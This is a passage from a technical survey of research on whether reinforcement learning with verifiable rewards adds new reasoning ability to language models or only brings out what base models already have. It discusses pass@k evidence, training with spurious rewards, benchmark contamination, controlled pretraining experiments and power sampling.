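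DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model clearly outperformed its base model at every number of attempts, while a version trained by reinforcement learning did not. Yue and colleagues conclude that the teacher gave the student new ways of reasoning. This is the best support in their study for the teacher explanation. However, the distilled model was also trained on about 800,000 examples, so the amount and variety of training may account for part of the difference.

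### Right answers from faulty reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with enough attempts can guess the right one by luck. Random guessing would find the answer to a given problem about 23% of the time in 256 attempts (1 − 0.999^256) and about 64% of the time in 1,024. At 1,024 attempts, it would "solve" about 19 of the 30 problems, as many as the trained 7-billion-parameter model did. Language models do not guess at random, but a high pass@1024 on AIME is weak evidence of reasoning unless someone has checked the working.

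Yue and colleagues checked by hand whether some of the correct answers came from sound reasoning. On GSM8K, they read the correct answers to problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with at least one sound solution. The trained model had also solved 25, 23 of them with at least one sound solution. On AIME, they first removed problems whose answers the base model could sometimes guess without any working, which left 18. Among the hardest of these, the base model had a sound solution to five of the six they could judge, and the trained model to four of six.

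Their standard may have been lenient. The paper prints two AIME solutions as examples of the base model reasoning correctly, and one of them contains two arithmetic errors. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel when it subtracts one total from the other, so it still reaches the correct answer of 73. It used a sound method rather than guessing, but a strict marker would reject the solution.

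Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, apply a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which uses the same estimator but counts an answer as correct only if its chain of thought is also accurate and complete. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so they used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek to judge each one several times, and checked some of its harder decisions themselves.

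They compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with DAPO-Qwen-32B, one of the strongly trained models from the earlier study. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as before, but on CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because the base model predates the test. The trained model had only a slight advantage on MATH500 and AMC23, because the base model needed only a few attempts to solve most problems properly, and it had no advantage on Minerva.

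Wen and colleagues also explain why training that checks only the final answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose that 20% of a model's solutions use sound reasoning, and that sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 10% of the time, so 26% of all answers are correct. In a large GRPO group, a solution with sound reasoning has an average advantage of +1.46 and one with faulty reasoning −0.36, so training favors sound reasoning. The argument fails on problems where faulty reasoning is more likely than sound reasoning to reach the right answer, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training would then reinforce the faulty reasoning. When they repeated the DAPO training, the model learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

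This result weakens the claim that the base model can already solve the hardest AIME problems. It does not settle the question, because a judge that requires complete working may mark down a base model for skipping steps. Guessing also cannot explain the programming results, where answers had to pass a set of tests and the starting models still overtook the trained ones.

### Longer training

NVIDIA's ProRL (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, is the most prominent claim that reinforcement learning can produce solutions absent from the base model. A survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, reports that it showed this. ProRL suggests that earlier experiments stayed within one field, such as mathematics, and stopped before the model had explored enough. But Wen and colleagues note that ProRL also acknowledges a loss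 of coverage, measured by pass@k, so longer training seems to add some solutions and remove others.

NVIDIA reported that another of its models, AceReason-Nemotron, solved four AIME 2024 problems that its starting model, DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen, had failed in 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues directly tested whether the starting model could solve them with more attempts. The web page for *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reports that the starting model solved three within 1,024 attempts and the last after 5,120. At least some of these successes may have been lucky guesses, although the page includes examples of the reasoning for each problem.

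A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will fail 64 times in a row 94% of the time, so the original result was weak evidence of a new ability. AceReason's developers have better evidence from programming. Wen and colleagues report that the trained model kept a lead on a recent version of LiveCodeBench and that its pass@k gains were statistically significant at up to 1,024 attempts. This conflicts with what Yue and colleagues found with other models on an earlier version of LiveCodeBench, which suggests the training recipe matters.

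### Sharpening and discovery

Researchers often use "sharpening" for the view that reinforcement learning only brings out existing ability, and "discovery" for the view that it creates new ability. Yue and colleagues' results support the sharpening view.

Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, argue that both can happen. They expect sharpening when the answers are short (under about 8,000 tokens), the training problems are narrow and the reward depends only on the final result. The easiest way to earn more reward is then to repeat whatever has worked, which they call a "rich-gets-richer" effect. Suppose a model uses one method in 30% of its solutions and another in 3%, and both work on most of the training problems. Training reinforces the common method ten times as often, so the rare one may disappear. The model would then be unable to solve problems that need it.

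This fits Yue and colleagues' own training run, which used 2,000 mathematics problems, a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer and a simple right-or-wrong reward. Supporters of sharpening also point out that training with uninformative or even incorrect rewards has improved scores on MATH500 and AMC, though such rewards could hardly have taught a model new mathematics. Power sampling uses the idea of sharpening to draw better answers from a base model without further training. Setlur and Kumar reply that training with uninformative or incorrect rewards has not produced comparable gains on harder contests such as AIME.

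They expect discovery when training leads a model to combine skills it already has. Many models are better at checking a solution than at producing one. A model that writes an attempt, checks it and revises it several times within one answer is more likely to succeed, so reinforcement learning favors longer chains of this kind. The base model has each skill but seldom combines them for long enough. In the researchers' own experiments, rewarding useful intermediate steps produced a model that solved many problems the starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts, while rewarding only the final answer rarely produced such a model.

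Pass@k can miss some of what training adds. If a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts and can recognize a mistake, ten tries within one long answer would succeed about 89% of the time. The base model reaches the same 89% with ten separate attempts, because pass@10 counts a problem as solved if any of the ten is correct. Training has taught the model to check its work and retry within a single answer, but at large k, pass@k shows an improvement only when a later try builds on an earlier one and solves a problem that fresh starts would not.

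The disagreement is partly about how rare a success must be before it counts as absent. Yue and colleagues suggest that training that generates millions of answers might find a solution with a probability of 1 in 10,000 or 100,000, but is extremely unlikely to find one at 1 in 10 billion. They do not claim that reinforcement learning can never go beyond the base model. R1-Zero's training involved about 5.3 million answers, so it could have reinforced solutions that a test with 1,024 attempts would usually miss. Hu and colleagues point to studies on synthetic tasks in which reinforcement learning extended a model's range only when earlier training had supplied the basic skills.

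### Larger models and models with tools

Most of these comparisons use models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. In a NeurIPS talk, Yue and colleagues said their conclusion also held in a preliminary test on Magistral Medium, a stronger model that the French company Mistral had trained by RLVR without distillation. They had also started comparing V3's base model with R1-Zero, the best-documented large case.

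Tools could change the result because one action can give a model information it needs for the next. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search tool. They varied the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed in each. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the model must search for the director's name and then for that person's nationality, so repeated attempts with a single search do not help.

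After GRPO on 200 questions, the model solved 81 of 100 such two-step questions at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 77 for the starting model. The gap widened as the number of attempts grew, the opposite of the usual pattern in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the model could do.

The numbers are too small to support that. The trained model gained five questions and lost one, and if training had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On 100 mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the same model gained three and lost three, so changes of this size can happen without relevant training. The trained model also did slightly worse than the starting model on a single attempt, 33.5% against 36.3%. Zhai and colleagues also find that training mostly shifted the model toward strategies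 it already had, which is closer to sharpening existing abilities than to discovering new ones.

Their comparison with SFT is stronger. A model fine-tuned on example solutions to the same 200 questions solved only 73 of the two-step questions. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine of the ten questions that only one of the two models solved. The fine-tuned model tried about 15 different sequences of searches per question, compared with 40 for the starting model and 45 after reinforcement learning. The researchers had built the fine-tuning examples from the data set's annotations, so the model learned one narrow procedure. SFT therefore does not always widen the range of problems a model can solve, and the benefit Yue and colleagues saw from distillation probably depends on a good teacher and varied examples.

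### When a rare success is useful

A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who cannot tell which answer is right. A majority vote will not select an answer that appears only once, and even a good checker may not be enough. A checker that accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones will accept one correct answer and an average of 2.55 wrong ones, so an accepted answer has only about a 28% chance of being right. Reasoning training is valuable to users largely because it makes this search unnecessary, and Yue and colleagues agree that it is useful for that reason.

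A reliable check makes rare successes usable. A programmer with a thorough set of tests can run the model 256 times and keep a program that passes. A developer can also use the check for training, because even at a success rate of 1 in 256, about 6% of GRPO groups of 16 answers contain a correct one.

### What a run of failures can establish

One confirmed success shows that the base model can solve a problem under the test conditions, but no number of failures can show that its success rate is zero. If all k attempts fail, the rate is below roughly 3/k with 95% confidence, which is 4.7% for 64 attempts, 1.2% for 256 and 0.3% for 1,024. This limit applies only to the prompt and sampling settings used. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples, so a better prompt might have produced more successes.

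For a developer who wants to know what others could get a base model to do, repeated sampling is therefore more useful for finding abilities than for ruling them out. AceReason's starting model failed all 64 attempts at each of four problems, and a developer who stopped testing there would have missed what further training made possible. Sampling the base model also cannot show what a stronger teacher could add. Nobody outside the company knows everything that went into Qwen's pretraining, so when a Qwen base model solves a problem, the result does not show whether it worked out the solution or remembered it.

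## Controlled training experiments: when ability is added and when it is brought out

Researchers can learn more about where the gain comes from by running the training themselves and changing one part of it at a time. Some keep the same public model and change the reward or the test. Others change what the model learned before this training. A few pretrain small models from scratch on data they generate, so they know exactly what the models have seen.

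### Training with useless rewards

If RLVR teaches a model mathematics, it should work only when the reward depends on whether the answers are right. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model, with GRPO for 300 steps under several rewards. They measured its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, where it scored 49.4% before training.

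| An answer earns the reward if | Gain on MATH500, in points |
|---|---|
| it is correct | 29.1 |
| it matches the model's most common answer in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| it matches a common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it contains something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

Unlike a reward decided by coin toss, the reward for wrong answers still carries some information, because many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones and the model had to finish a solution to be rewarded. The coin tosses can't have helped just because most of the rewarded answers happened to be correct, since most of the penalized answers would then have been correct too.

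These rewards mostly failed on other families of models. Llama and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 improved little or got worse when the reward was random or favored wrong answers, although OLMo 2 gained clearly from correct rewards. Shao and colleagues also tried two published methods that need few or no correct answers, and both worked on Qwen models but rarely on the others. Because much of the research on RLVR had used only Qwen models, Shao and colleagues advise testing any new reward on several families.

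They trace part of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before the training, 65% of its MATH500 answers contained code, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It was right in 60.9% of answers with code and 28% of those without. Training with the useless rewards raised the share with code to about 90% or more. Averaged over the rewards, 58% of the gain came from problems where the model switched from words to code.

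Shao and colleagues then brought out the habit without any training by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised the model's score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had never written code on these problems, from 36.8% to 15.2%. Qwen2.5-7B, Alibaba's general model of the same size, wrote code in 92% of its answers but was more accurate when it didn't. Nearly all of its gain from training came from problems where it stopped writing code.

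However, writing code can't be the only useful habit. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any answer containing Python, rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B for putting its answer in a box no longer helped, but rewarding it for wrong answers raised its MATH500 score as much as before. They suggest that training also made the model repeat itself less.

### Checking for memorized problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's gains came from test problems it had seen in pretraining. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and counted how often the models wrote the rest word for word. The table gives the percentage of problems completed this way. LiveMathBench is a set of recent problems, and the table uses its May 2025 version.

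| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH500 problems correctly when given only 60% of each problem's text. This is strong evidence of contamination. A low completion rate is weaker evidence that a test is uncontaminated, because a model may have learned an answer or a method in training without being able to reproduce the problem's wording.

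The gains from useless rewards follow the same pattern. On AIME 2024, Shao and colleagues found that random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, which appeared after the models' training data ended, the substitutes for correct rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

For a cleaner test, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from random numbers. The answers often have many decimal places, so a right-or-wrong reward would almost never be positive. They gave partial credit instead:

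reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

where a is the model's answer and b the correct one. (They add a small constant to |b| to avoid dividing by zero.) An answer that misses 100 by 0.1 earns about 0.95.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 such problems and tested it on another 300, once with 5-step expressions and once with 10-step expressions. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain. Reversed rewards made performance collapse.

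They conclude that contamination, rather than mathematical strength, explains the gains from useless rewards. The results support a large role for contamination, but the clean test's problems are also of a different kind from those in MATH500. Writing code that never runs may help a model organize a competition problem like those in MATH500 but do little for the clean test's long calculations with decimals. So the test doesn't rule out that Qwen's habits also contributed.

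Part of the gain was also an artifact of how the researchers posed the questions. Alibaba supplies a chat template, a fixed frame of text around each question, and Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse with it than without it. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only brought it back to the level it could reach without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related complaint about several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They compare the papers' starting scores with official or standardized ones, and argue that a trained model should at least beat the same base model with a few worked examples in its prompt.

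### How random rewards can have an effect

The two groups agree on a mechanism but disagree about what it strengthens. GRPO's clipping, which limits how far one batch can change the model, affects some tokens more than others. As a result, the effects of random rewards don't cancel out, even though these rewards push each token's probability up as often as down.

Wu and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 85%, where clipping limits the change to 20% of its value in either direction. The upper limit would be 102%, which no probability can reach, so clipping never blocks an increase. The lower limit is 68%, and if random updates take the probability below that, clipping blocks further decreases but still allows increases. For a token with a probability of 50%, the limits are 40% and 60%, and the two effects balance. Over many updates, tokens that were already very likely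 become more likely.

Shao and colleagues think this strengthens habits such as writing code, while Wu and colleagues think it strengthens remembered answers. The first version of *Spurious Rewards* left the mechanism open, but the February 2026 version gives clipping as the explanation. When Shao and colleagues tested this by removing clipping in three ways, the steady rise disappeared, though individual runs still got better or worse by chance.

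Habit and memory are also hard to separate. Wu and colleagues found Python code in Qwen's solutions to the truncated problems, so the pretraining data may have contained these problems together with solutions in code. But Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in well-known problems, which a stored answer cannot explain. When they changed the story around the numbers, the model stopped using code. The model probably remembers some answers and also has a method that works on similar problems.

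Other researchers argue that clipping has too small an effect to provide a training signal, according to a review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026). The review also notes that random rewards have helped some models outside the Qwen family too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) proposes that the outcome depends on the model's strength, because a strong model writes few wrong answers and random rewards therefore have fewer chances to reinforce one by accident.

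Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested that idea on OLMo 2, whose developers have released copies saved throughout its training. They compared a copy from the end of pretraining with one from shortly after the start of mid-training, a further stretch of training on selected, higher-quality text. They trained both copies on identical answers with identical random rewards, so the number of wrong answers rewarded by chance was the same for both. The later copy still gained more on newly generated arithmetic problems. When the answers came from the earlier copy, the later copy gained 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6, averaged over 16 runs. When the answers came from the later copy, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9 points.

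Mao and colleagues argue that contamination can't be the whole explanation, because the problems were new. But their most striking figures need caution. In one run, the later copy rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, a gain of 66.5 points, while the other 15 runs in its group gained only about 5.5 points combined. Random rewards send the model on a random walk, and a researcher who picks the best run uses the correct answers to choose it.

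In a further experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions in the training prompts with random tokens, so there was no problem to solve. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem step by step, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no run scored above 23%. Both conditions had the same number of runs, so luck in choosing the best one can't easily explain the difference. The instruction seems to bring out a way of working that random updates can then strengthen.

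*Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. The clipping effect probably had little to do with R1 anyway, because it depends on the lower limit, which DeepSeek's loose setting disabled in the first reinforcement stage.

### The base model's habits

If some base models gain more because of their habits, giving those habits to another model should help it too. Gandhi and colleagues tested this idea in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

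Before reinforcement learning, Qwen checked its results and backed out of failed attempts more often than Llama did. Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on a small set of worked solutions that showed these behaviors, and after the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or outperformed Qwen. Solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as correct ones, provided they showed the behaviors. So Llama needed the examples to teach it a way of working that reinforcement learning could reward, not more arithmetic. Gandhi and colleagues got a similar effect by further pretraining Llama on mathematical text they had selected and rewritten to show the behaviors.

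*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to training on as few as eight problems, training on sets in which up to 90% of the answer labels were wrong, and training with rewards that the model generated from its own outputs.

When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained on eight mathematics problems, its reward rose for about 300 steps and its MATH500 score rose by 29.7 points. Training on 2,048 problems gave nearly the same results at that stage. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's reward peaked after only 55 steps, and its score rose by 10.8 points. Llama also learned to give the wrong answers in mislabeled data almost as quickly as the right ones in clean data, which suggests that it was memorizing.

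Llama's answers varied more than Qwen's, so lack of variety was not its problem. Rahman and colleagues had another language model judge whether the reasoning in each correct answer supported the result. In mathematics, Llama's reasoning supported the result much less often than Qwen's. Qwen's tolerance for wrong labels depended on the subject. It still improved in mathematics and science when 70% of the labels were wrong, but on problems about graphs, which are rare in pretraining data, 50% wrong labels hurt its results.

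They then tried to fix Llama-3.2-3B. They used two versions of the base model, one with further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and one without. They fine-tuned each version on 43,500 problems, either with full reasoning or with only the final solutions, and then applied reinforcement learning.

Fine-tuning on full reasoning was the only treatment that led to large gains from eight problems or from majority voting. Adding further pretraining made those gains much larger, and when 70% of the labels were wrong, Llama needed both treatments to improve substantially. Further pretraining followed by fine-tuning on final solutions gave modest gains with the noisy labels but failed with eight problems and with majority voting. Llama's instruction-trained version did not improve in any of the three cases, although it had gained 10.8 points from eight problems in the earlier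 runs, so the training settings must matter as well.

Rahman and colleagues took the reasoning from OpenThoughts, whose solutions came from R1, so their experiment can't separate the effect of better habits from that of a stronger teacher. Gandhi and colleagues' result with wrong solutions makes habits the more likely explanation for at least part of the effect. *OctoThinker* (2025) also supports the idea that Llama's weakness lies in its earlier training. After additional training on structured reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning, its Llama models reached about the level of Qwen models.

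### What the pretraining data contained

Public models have unknown training histories, so some researchers pretrain their own. Zhao and colleagues did this in *Echo Chamber* (2025), with models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters. They mixed general mathematical text with several sets of worked solutions, each in a recognizable style. For example, one set contained short Python programs and another contained ordinary prose.

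After pretraining, the models could write in any of these styles. Reinforcement learning on grade-school problems soon made one style dominate and the others nearly disappear. Accuracy rose, and the answers became less varied. The dominant style was usually, but not always, the most accurate one for that model, and it tended to be prose in larger models and code in smaller ones. This is the same kind of change as Qwen's shift to Python, except that Zhao and colleagues knew where each style had come from.

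Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, also controlled the difficulty of the problems. They trained 100-million-parameter models entirely on generated word problems. Each problem describes a network of quantities, such as the numbers of different animals in several zoos, and its difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations needed to find the answer. The same network can appear in another setting, such as teachers in schools.

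Pretraining used 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Zhang and colleagues then applied GRPO to 200,000 problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step and the final answer were right. This rules out the lucky guesses that make pass@k hard to interpret on AIME.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, training raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On harder problems, the result depended on which problems were used for training. Problems with 11 to 14 operations lay just beyond the pretraining data, and the base model could solve some of them in 128 attempts. Training on these problems raised pass@128 both for them and for problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost always failed. The largest improvement was 42%. Training on easier problems or on problems with 17 to 20 operations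 worked less well.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning adds real ability only when pretraining has left room for improvement on the task and the training problems are at the edge of what the model can do. They recommend choosing problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves, and repeating the selection as the model improves.

The first condition is partly a ceiling effect, because the base model's pass@128 on problems with 2 to 10 operations was already close to its maximum and could hardly rise. The results on harder problems are more informative, but a model that fails 128 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 2%. The base model may therefore have already been able to produce some of the "new" solutions, though rarely.

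In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems with up to 20 operations in one setting and varied how much data they added from a second setting. The added data contained only two-operation problems, the simplest kind. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model failed to transfer its skill to it. At 1%, the model learned to solve problems there with up to 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by as much as 60%. Its correct solutions to the hardest problems also had structures less like those it had seen in the first setting. The base model needed some basic knowledge of the second setting, but reinforcement learning could then teach it to combine that knowledge in ways that pretraining had not shown.

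They also compared ways to use a fixed amount of compute after pretraining. Training on worked problems with 11 to 14 operations followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Accuracy on problems with 11 to 14 operations was highest when reinforcement learning took 20% of the compute, while a share of 80% was better for problems with 15 to 20. The best split therefore depended on how far the problems went beyond the model's earlier data. This is one of the few direct comparisons of how much additional compute helps in each kind of training.

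Finally, Zhang and colleagues gave credit for correct steps as well as correct answers. This raised pass@1 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by 4% to 5% and reduced errors in the reasoning. Their generator can check every step automatically, which is rarely possible with real problems.

### Reinforcement learning on unfinished base models

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of pretraining. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved copies during training. They then trained each copy further with reinforcement learning, SFT, or both in turn.

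Reinforcement learning worked surprisingly early. After 4 billion tokens, it raised the share of GSM8K problems the model solved from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, reinforcement learning alone did as well as SFT followed by reinforcement learning, even though post-training then included no worked solutions. But between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs did not improve at all, and the reported gains exclude them.

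The method was weaker on harder competition problems, and Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. They pretrained a larger model, with 4 billion parameters, which was a better base model, but reinforcement learning improved it by no more points than it had improved the small one. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the small model's pretraining made the gain from reinforcement learning much larger. These results support the idea, suggested by DeepSeek's early failures, that what a model has learned matters more than its size.

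Reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When it followed SFT on the same questions, it raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues infer that the loss of coverage in earlier studies comes from the SFT stage, not from reinforcement learning. Their evidence is too limited for such a general claim. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts already has a 48% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts, so making existing solutions more likely can raise pass@32 considerably. In Yue and colleagues' tests, the base models often needed more than 32 attempts to catch up with the models trained by reinforcement learning.

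SFT on one solution per problem gave a lower pass@1 than reinforcement learning, but SFT on an average of 23 solutions per problem gave the best pass@32. Both versions of SFT lowered scores on general tests by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged.

Mao and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to copies of OLMo 2 saved partway through training. Correct rewards did little for copies from early in pretraining but worked for later ones. Random rewards produced large gains in some runs, but only with copies saved after mid-training had started. A copy's starting score did not reliably show how much it could improve. Two copies both scored 3.5% on the arithmetic problems, but with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

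Pass@k is a better early indicator. Bansal and colleagues found that base models with a higher pass@k generally performed better after reinforcement learning. Measuring it takes little compute, so it is a practical first check of what further training might achieve.

### Combining known skills

The clearest way to test whether reinforcement learning can assemble known pieces into new solutions is to invent the pieces. Yuan and colleagues did this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). They wrote functions that change strings of letters in different ways and gave them meaningless names, so a model could not know from pretraining what each one did. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the individual functions through SFT. Then they hid the definitions and asked it to apply several functions in sequence.

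Reinforcement learning on sequences of two functions taught the model to handle new pairs and longer sequences it had never trained on. Neither practice on single functions nor SFT on correct solutions to the same two-function problems had this effect. The skill of combining functions also carried over to a different task, as long as the model could already perform that task's basic operations.

Yuan and colleagues regard the ability to combine functions as a new skill. Someone who thinks RLVR only brings out existing ability could reply that Llama learned to carry out steps in sequence during pretraining and only needed to apply this to unfamiliar functions. That reply is hard to rule out, but it makes the claim about existing ability much weaker, because if "existing ability" includes every combination of known operations, it includes most of what people mean by learning to solve harder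 problems.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis and colleagues, 2025) shows how a rare method can become dominant. Its main example is parity, or whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. Changing any digit changes the answer, so a model that overlooks one digit can do no better than guess. But the task is easy when the model works through the string one digit at a time and keeps a running result.

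Suppose that 1% of the pretraining examples show this working and the other 99% give only the answer. A model that learns to predict such text will copy the proportions. It works the problem out 1% of the time and guesses the rest of the time, because learning to give the answer directly would require an enormous amount of data or computing. It is therefore right about 50.5% of the time.

If the model is then trained repeatedly on its own correct answers, the ratio of worked answers to guesses doubles in each round, because nearly all the worked answers are correct but only half the guesses are. The ratio starts at 1 to 99, so worked answers make up 56% of the total after seven rounds and 91% after ten. The answers become longer and more accurate together, as R1-Zero's did. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a simplified model trained in these stages learns parity efficiently unless the share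 of worked examples is exponentially small in the length of the string. They found similar behavior when they trained Llama models on mixtures of short and long solutions to mathematics problems.

Parity also shows why the two sides can describe the same result differently. The base model already had the method, so reinforcement learning only brought it out. But the base model was barely more accurate than a coin flip, and more pretraining on the same mixture would have improved it very inefficiently. Pass@k would not have revealed the method, because random guessing gives a correct answer within ten attempts 99.9% of the time.

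### Which findings conflict

Sorting the results by test resolves much of the disagreement over useless rewards. The large gains are on tests that Qwen models can partly recite, and on AIME 2025 Shao and colleagues' results fit Wu and colleagues' account. Correct rewards did better on every clean test, so neither study implies that they are unnecessary.

Yue and colleagues found that base models catch up, which also seems to contradict the new skills that Yuan and colleagues report. Zhang and colleagues argue that the two groups studied different conditions. Public models have already seen a great deal of ordinary mathematics and code, so training on these mostly makes their solutions more reliable, while invented tasks leave them more to learn.

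This explains only some of the results. On Omni-MATH, Yue and colleagues' base model had plenty of room for improvement and solved many of the training problems on some attempts, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, but training still lowered its coverage. One likely reason is that the model trained repeatedly on the same small set of problems, whereas Zhang and colleagues used 200,000. Nobody has tested this by repeating one experiment with the other's amount of data.

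The claim that SFT causes the loss of coverage is harder to reconcile with earlier results, because Yue and colleagues saw the loss in Qwen base models that had no separate SFT stage. Qwen's pretraining may have included enough worked solutions to have much the same effect as SFT, but only Alibaba could check that.

### How far the small experiments carry over

The synthetic studies are most useful for showing what is possible. Zhang and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning can extend a model's range, and Yuan and colleagues showed that it can teach combinations where SFT fails. These results don't establish how often this happens in large models. Real problems rarely divide into known operations, and a checker that sees only the final answer gives less protection against faulty reasoning.

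The thresholds are unlikely to carry over to large models. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 1% of the pretraining data was about 100 million tokens on one narrow setting. For V3, 1% would be 148 billion tokens, far more than most subjects receive. A large model may need a certain number of examples rather than a certain share of the data, or it may learn the basic pieces of one subject from another. Experiments on models with 100 million parameters cannot show which of these is true.

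The need for suitable earlier training is better supported, because it appears with real text as well as invented problems, and in models from 100 million to 8 billion parameters. Rahman and colleagues' work on Llama suggests that if a developer left reasoning examples out of pretraining to make a public base model hard to turn into a reasoning model, others could restore much of what was missing. They used 52 billion tokens of further pretraining, about 0.6% of the 9 trillion that Meta had used. For a model with 3 billion parameters, that takes about 10^21 FLOP, or roughly $1,000 to $2,000 at the rental prices used earlier. The cost grows with the size of the model, but the text and the reasoning examples are already public.

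## Interventions on the model: how little has to change

Researchers can also leave the base model's training alone and change something else, such as how the model picks its tokens or a few of the numbers inside it. They then measure how much of the trained model's gain comes back:

recovery = (score with the change − base score) / (trained score − base score)

When a small change recovers most of the gain, many researchers conclude that the base model already had the ability. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what the change contains and on who or what chose it.

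### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

If reinforcement learning only makes a base model's likely solutions more likely, a sampling method should be able to do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with the power distribution, which makes the probability of a whole answer x proportional to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the answer's probability under the base model. They set α to 4, so an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

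Low-temperature sampling, the usual way to make output less random, sharpens the choice of each token separately. Sampling from the power distribution instead favors openings that lead to a highly probable solution. Suppose that one opening leads to a single solution with a probability of 40%, and another leads to three solutions with a probability of 20% each. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling is more likely to choose the second opening, because 0.6² is more than 0.4². Sampling from the power distribution is more likely to choose the first, because 0.4² is more than 3 × 0.2².

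A program can't add up the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution with Metropolis–Hastings, a standard sampling method. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps either the old or the new version. It does this ten times before moving on to the next block. If the model wrote the new endings by ordinary sampling, the program would always accept an ending at least as probable as the old one, and would accept an ending half as probable with a chance of 1 / 2^(α−1), which is one in eight when α = 4. Karan and Du have the model write the endings at a low temperature, so these chances need a further correction.

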